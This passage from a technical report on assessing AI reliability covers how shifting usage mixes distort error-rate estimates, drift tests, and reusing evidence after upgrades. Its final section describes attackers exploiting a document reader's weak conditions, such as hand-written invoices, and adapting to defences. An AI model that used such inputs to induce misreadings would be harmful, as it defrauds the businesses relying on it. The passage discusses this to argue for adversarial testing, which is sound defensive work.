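The evidence on this point is weaker because none of these studies measured error rates with a careful oracle before and after a shift. Anthropic had Claude judge whether conversations succeeded. In the January 2026 report, it rated 78% of conversations about managing everyday life as successful, compared with 61% of those about software development. If tasks as easy as everyday ones had entirely replaced the six-point fall in computing tasks, the average success rate would have risen by about one point (6% × 17 points) with no change in the model. Real replacement tasks were probably more varied, so this is only a rough estimate.

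Anthropic's March 2026 report comes closest to separating the effect of task mix from the effect of error rates. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrowly defined task, so roughly 2 points came from experienced users bringing different tasks and 3 from better results on the same tasks. When the comparison also controlled for model, type of use and country, the gap was about 4 points.

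If experience causes the 3-point gap, a service's error rates would fall as its users learned, even if the model didn't change, and a burst of new sign-ups would raise them again. But Anthropic points out that early users may have differed from the start, and that people who had poor results may have left before the sample was taken. Claude also judged the success of its own conversations, so the figures are better evidence of differences between groups than of the actual failure rate.

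User satisfaction is even harder to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues found that good interactions with ChatGPT were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025, but the models and the topics both changed over that period. The ratio of good to bad ranged from 1.7 for multimedia to more than 7 for self-expression. Both topics grew, which would have pulled the average in opposite directions. The classifier also agreed poorly with human judges, as noted earlier.

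### Evidence that users respond to the system

Anthropic's users match the model to the task. In the March 2026 report, people with paid accounts chose Opus, the most capable class of Claude models, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai, and by 2.8 points among businesses using the API, for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the occupation that normally does the task. If Opus showed a higher overall error rate than a cheaper model, the reason could be that it was given harder tasks.

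The January 2026 report describes the same problem for comparisons over time. Users choose which tasks to bring, so if they avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, the observed success rate overstates how well it would do on all the tasks they might have brought. A better model may not have a higher success rate, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks. Counting task types would not reveal this within-condition shift.

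*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual participants' topics became steadily more diverse, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o, and moved towards sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. The paper interprets this as a possible sign of growing trust and reliance. The timing doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the change, since participants were also gaining experience. Whatever the cause, health questions became a larger part of the profile, and a wrong answer to one can do more damage than a wrong answer about a recipe.

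One way to deal with responsive use is to publish two overall error rates for each version. A rate with fixed weights shows whether the system improved, much as a price index with a fixed basket of goods shows whether prices rose. A rate with current weights shows how often users now encounter errors. For the document reader, the fixed-weight rate fell from 2.25% to 2.01% while the current-weight rate rose to 3.33%. Both rates are correct, but a manager who saw only the second might cancel a useful upgrade.

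Before upgrading everyone, the company could also test how people will respond by giving the new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its staff and comparing what they send with what the rest send to the old one. Because the groups are random, a season or a marketing campaign affects both equally. Replaying an earlier model's conversations, as OpenAI does to predict failure rates before release, can't show how people will respond to the new version, since those users were reacting to the earlier model. Staff may need several weeks to learn what the new version can do, so the trial shouldn't end after a few days.

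### Comparing current weights with the old ones

Monitoring first requires a log of each demand's date and condition, the version of the system that handled it, and the version of the labeller, the software that assigned the condition. The labeller's version matters because a new labeller can look like drift. For example, the share of directive conversations fell from 39% to 32% between Anthropic's reports on August and November 2025, but Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the model that classifies conversations between those reports. Anthropic says that the effects of changing the classifier tend to be modest. An assessor can check the size of the effect by running both labellers on the same sample of old demands.

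Suppose the document-reading company draws 1,000 recent pages at random and finds 780 typed, 165 scanned and 55 handwritten. Its profile predicted 800, 170 and 30. A chi-square test divides the square of each difference by the expected count and adds up the results:

20²/800 + 5²/170 + 25²/30 = 21.5

With three conditions, this total exceeds 6.0 only 5% of the time if the weights haven't changed, so 21.5 is strong evidence that the mix has shifted. But this calculation treats the original weights as exact. If they also came from a sample of 1,000 pages, comparing the two samples gives 7.7. If the pages arrive in files of 20, each containing a single type, 1,000 pages amount to only 50 independent observations. The 21.5 would then shrink to about 1.1, and one or two extra handwritten files could explain the difference.

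The test can't show whether a change matters. For that, the company should calculate the projected change in the overall error rate by multiplying each change in weight by the error rate for that condition:

−2% × 1% − 0.5% × 5% + 2.5% × 20% = +0.46 points

This would raise the overall rate to about 2.7%. The projected change and the test can easily disagree, as the table shows.

| Pages counted | Typed, scanned, handwritten | Chi-square total | Projected change in error rate |
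|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 79%, 18%, 3% | 71 | +0.04 points |
| 1,000 | 78%, 16.5%, 5.5% | 21.5 | +0.46 points |
| 100 | 77%, 17%, 6% | 3.1 | +0.57 points |

In the largest sample, the chi-square test flags a trivial change. It flags nothing in the smallest sample, even though the projected change there is the biggest of the three. With so few pages, that projection has a standard error of about 0.46 points, so the company should count more pages before deciding anything. The test is also unreliable when a condition's expected count is as low as 3. The decision should therefore depend on the projected change and its uncertainty, with the test as a check on whether chance could explain the change.

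If the company runs the test every week with a 5% threshold, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In this example, chance alone produces a total above 13.8 once in 1,000 tests, and using that as the threshold lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions. The company should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier where it can, because weekends, holidays and deadlines change the mixture every year without changing the long-run average.

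### Checking inside each condition

Counting takes little effort, but it can't detect a shift within a condition. To detect one, the company must draw new pages at random from each condition and have people check the model's output. An increase in the handwriting error rate from 20% to 35% would be easy to detect with a sample of 100 pages, because the standard error at the old rate is 4 points and 35% is almost four standard errors above 20%.

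A change in the error rate on typed pages is harder to detect. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the overall error rate would rise by 0.8 points, more than the 0.45 points that the phone photographs add. But in a sample of 500 typed pages, the company would expect only 5 failures before the change and 10 after. An alarm set at 10 failures would have about a 3% chance of going off if nothing had changed, and only a 54% chance of catching the doubling. Common conditions with low error rates therefore need large samples, even though their individual failures look less worrying.

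The company can collect these samples gradually, for example by checking 50 typed pages a week for ten weeks to reach 500. It can pool the results as long as the error rate looks stable. A sudden change in the input, such as a new file format, is a reason to check a larger batch at once. The model's own confidence is a less reliable warning sign, because a model can be confidently wrong on inputs it has never seen.

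The labelling software should also be able to return "none of these", and people should read a random sample from every condition to find demands that it has put in the wrong one. If the company wants its estimate to stay below 3% even if every untested page fails, it can tolerate an untested share of only 0.77%. A small test can greatly reduce this worst-case estimate. If the model fails on 10 of 100 Greek pages, the 2% of pages in Greek raise the overall rate from 2.25% to only 2.4%.

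Sorting usage by a fixed list of tasks may reveal few new kinds of demand. Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier samples, but it sorts work tasks using a standard US database of occupations, which already covers most paid work. A narrower service has a shorter list, so it will more often get requests that the list doesn't cover.

### Splitting a change into weights and rates

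When the overall error rate changes, the company needs to know how much of the change came from the weights and how much from each condition's error rate. Demographers separate the two kinds of change when they compare death rates, and the same method works here. The part due to weights is the change in each condition's weight times the average of its old and new error rates, summed over all conditions. The part due to error rates is the change in each condition's error rate times the average of its old and new weights, summed the same way.

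Suppose handwriting grows from 3% to 6% of pages, typed pages fall to 77%, and the error rate on handwriting rises from 20% to 30%. The overall error rate then rises by 1.17 points, from 2.25% to 3.42%.

| Condition | Part due to weights | Part due to rates |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | −3% × 1% = −0.03 | 0 |
| Scanned | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten | 3% × 25% = +0.75 | 10% × 4.5% = +0.45 |
| Total | +0.72 points | +0.45 points |

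With the old error rates, the new weights alone would add only 0.57 points, and with the old weights, the new rate alone would add 0.30. The remaining 0.30 points appear only because both changed, and using averages splits them equally between the two causes. Any method has to assign this overlap somehow, so assessors should use the same method each time.

The part due to weights is usually much more certain than the part due to rates, because the company can easily count thousands of pages. If it measured the new error rates on 500 typed pages, 500 scans and 100 handwritten ones, the part due to rates would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, larger than the 0.45 points it is trying to measure. Most of that uncertainty comes from typed pages, even though their estimated error rate didn't change.

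If the rates seem to have changed, the cause could be the pages, the model or the judge. Zhao stresses that a change in each of these invalidates a different part of the assessment. The company can tell them apart if it has kept its old test pages and outputs. It first has the current judge regrade the old outputs. If the grades change, the judge has changed. It then runs the current model on the old pages. Suppose the model used to fail on 20% of handwritten pages and now fails on 30% of recent ones. If it still fails on 20% of the old handwritten pages, the new pages are harder. If it now fails on 30% of the old ones too, the model or something around it has changed.

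This check is especially important when a company uses a supplier's model over the internet. Zhao cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only a few months apart. The system prompt, filters and other parts of the service can also change. A model that samples its output will give slightly different results each time, so the company should run the old pages more than once before concluding that something has changed.

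### When to reweight, retest or withdraw

Zhao proposes lightweight monitoring between fuller rounds of testing, which takes less work than repeating the whole assessment after every release. The table lists a suggested response to each finding.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The weights have changed, and recent samples match the old error rates | Recalculate the figure and its interval with the new weights, and add tests in any condition that has grown |
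| The error rate in one condition has changed | Retest that condition and stop using its old results |
| Too many demands fit no condition | Test them as a new condition, and until then state what share of use the figure covers |
| The model, system prompt or another part of the service has changed | Retest every condition before release, and count the weights again afterwards |
| The judge or the scoring rules have changed | Grade the stored outputs again and recalculate the figure |
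| The upper bound exceeds the requirement, or the company can't measure a change that might push it there | Withdraw the figure |

Withdrawing the figure means nobody should use it to justify a decision. It doesn't show that the system has become too unreliable. The company can decide separately whether to keep using the system while it collects new evidence, for example with a person checking every handwritten page.

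The company should choose its triggers before it starts monitoring, and base them on the margin between its figure and its requirement. The usual upper bound on the document reader's error rate was 2.9% against a limit of 3%. Handwriting can grow to only about 3.5% of pages before the bound exceeds the limit, so that share is a natural trigger. If the company has already worked out ranges for the weights, they give the same kind of limit for several conditions at once.

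The margin also determines how often to count. If the company's mixture changed as fast as ChatGPT's, about 1.6% of its pages would change type each month. In the worst case, those pages would all move from typed to handwritten, adding 0.3 points a month to the error rate. That could use up a margin of 0.1 points in ten days and a margin of one point in about three months. Most changes would do less harm, but a figure that only just meets its requirement needs almost continuous monitoring. A product launch, a new group of customers or the closure of an alternative service should trigger a count even if none is scheduled.

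### What old evidence is worth after an upgrade

When a new version replaces the old one, some evidence carries over. The company can reuse its 1,500 test pages, which already have correct transcriptions, unless the developers used those pages to improve the new version. The old weights are a reasonable starting point, but staff may send the new version different pages. The company needs to recheck the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, because the new version may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

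The old error rates are harder to reuse. Zhao refers to a 2020 paper by Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao on assessing a new system that people believe to be better than the one it replaces. Even if the new system is at least as good as the old one, treating the old system's record as a cautious starting point can be too optimistic, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose experience with the old system suggests two equally likely failure rates, once in 100 demands and once in 10,000. The assessor is certain the new system is no worse, so gives it the same two rates with the same probabilities, and then runs 500 tests, which all pass. A system that failed once in 100 demands would pass them all only 0.7% of the time. The tests therefore almost rule out that rate, and the average estimated failure rate falls to 0.017%.

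But the new system might be moderately better than a bad old one, failing three times in 1,000 demands instead of ten. Such a system would pass all 500 tests 22% of the time, so passing them is much weaker evidence against this possibility. If the assessor replaces the possible 1% failure rate with 0.3%, the average estimate after the same 500 passes is 0.065%, nearly four times as high. The estimate is higher even though the assumed system is better, because tests detect a high failure rate more easily than a moderate one. So even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better can't safely rely on the old system's record instead of testing.

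The certainty is also hard to justify. Suppose the new document reader fails on 100 of the 1,500 test pages, compared with 130 for the old one. If the new reader corrected 50 of the old failures but failed on 20 pages that the old one read correctly, it is better on average, but a customer whose pages resemble those 20 would be worse off. A shift towards such pages could make the upgrade a mistake.

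One compromise is to give old tests less weight than new ones. If the company counts each old test as a tenth of a test, its 5 failures on 500 typed pages become half a failure on 50 pages, and a modest number of new tests will outweigh them. The assessor has to choose the fraction by judgement, because the old results can't determine it, and should therefore report the figure with and without the old evidence. If the new version meets its requirement only with the old results included, it needs more testing. The same applies to a small update, such as a new system prompt, although an assessor might reasonably give the old tests more weight there after comparing both versions on the same pages.

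### Why attackers fall outside any profile

A weighted average describes users who choose inputs for their own reasons and only occasionally run into a failure, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who looks for failures. If the document reader misreads an amount or account number on 0.245% of all pages but on 4% of handwritten ones, a fraudster who wants it to misread an invoice will write the invoice by hand, making the chance of success about 16 times the average rate. After 25 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 64%.

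Even the 4% is an average over ordinary handwriting. Once an attacker finds a page that the model misreads every time, the success rate stays close to 100% until someone fixes the problem. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million demands can thus become routine. The useful questions for security are whether an attacker can find an input that makes the model fail, how long the search takes and how much damage a success would do.

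If an assessor treats attacks as another condition, counting the attempts in the log and measuring how often they succeed, the result describes past attackers facing past defences. It may help a company estimate its security team's workload, but it is a poor basis for prediction. Zhao points out that attackers can adapt their inputs to whatever defences they meet, so a sample of ordinary use may not predict how often they succeed. If the company repairs the most common attack, attackers will try others, and if someone publishes a successful attack, attempts to use it could rise from none to thousands in a day. The weight of a condition then depends on its error rate, a dependence that an operational profile leaves out.

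Attacks can also distort the weights for ordinary use. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic left the Seychelles and the US state of Wyoming out of its geographic analyses because much of the traffic from each was abusive during the sampling period. A company should therefore label suspected attacks, remove them from the weights and report their number separately. It should also state that its claim covers ordinary use.

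Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues likewise distinguish reliability, which assessors can study in benign use, from security, which requires them to analyse a threat actor. Zhao recommends supporting a security claim with adversarial testing and worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning. Such a claim might state what access the attackers had, how long they searched and what they managed to make the system do. A small error rate in ordinary use can't replace such a claim.

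The company also needs to decide what counts as an attack without considering whether the system failed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a failure, and reviewers label 10 of the 20 as attacks because the requests look strange. The error rate appears to fall from 2% to about 1%, but some of those requests may have come from ordinary customers, and nobody examined the equally strange requests that the system handled well. Reviewers should apply the same written definition to every conversation, and ideally see only what the user wrote.
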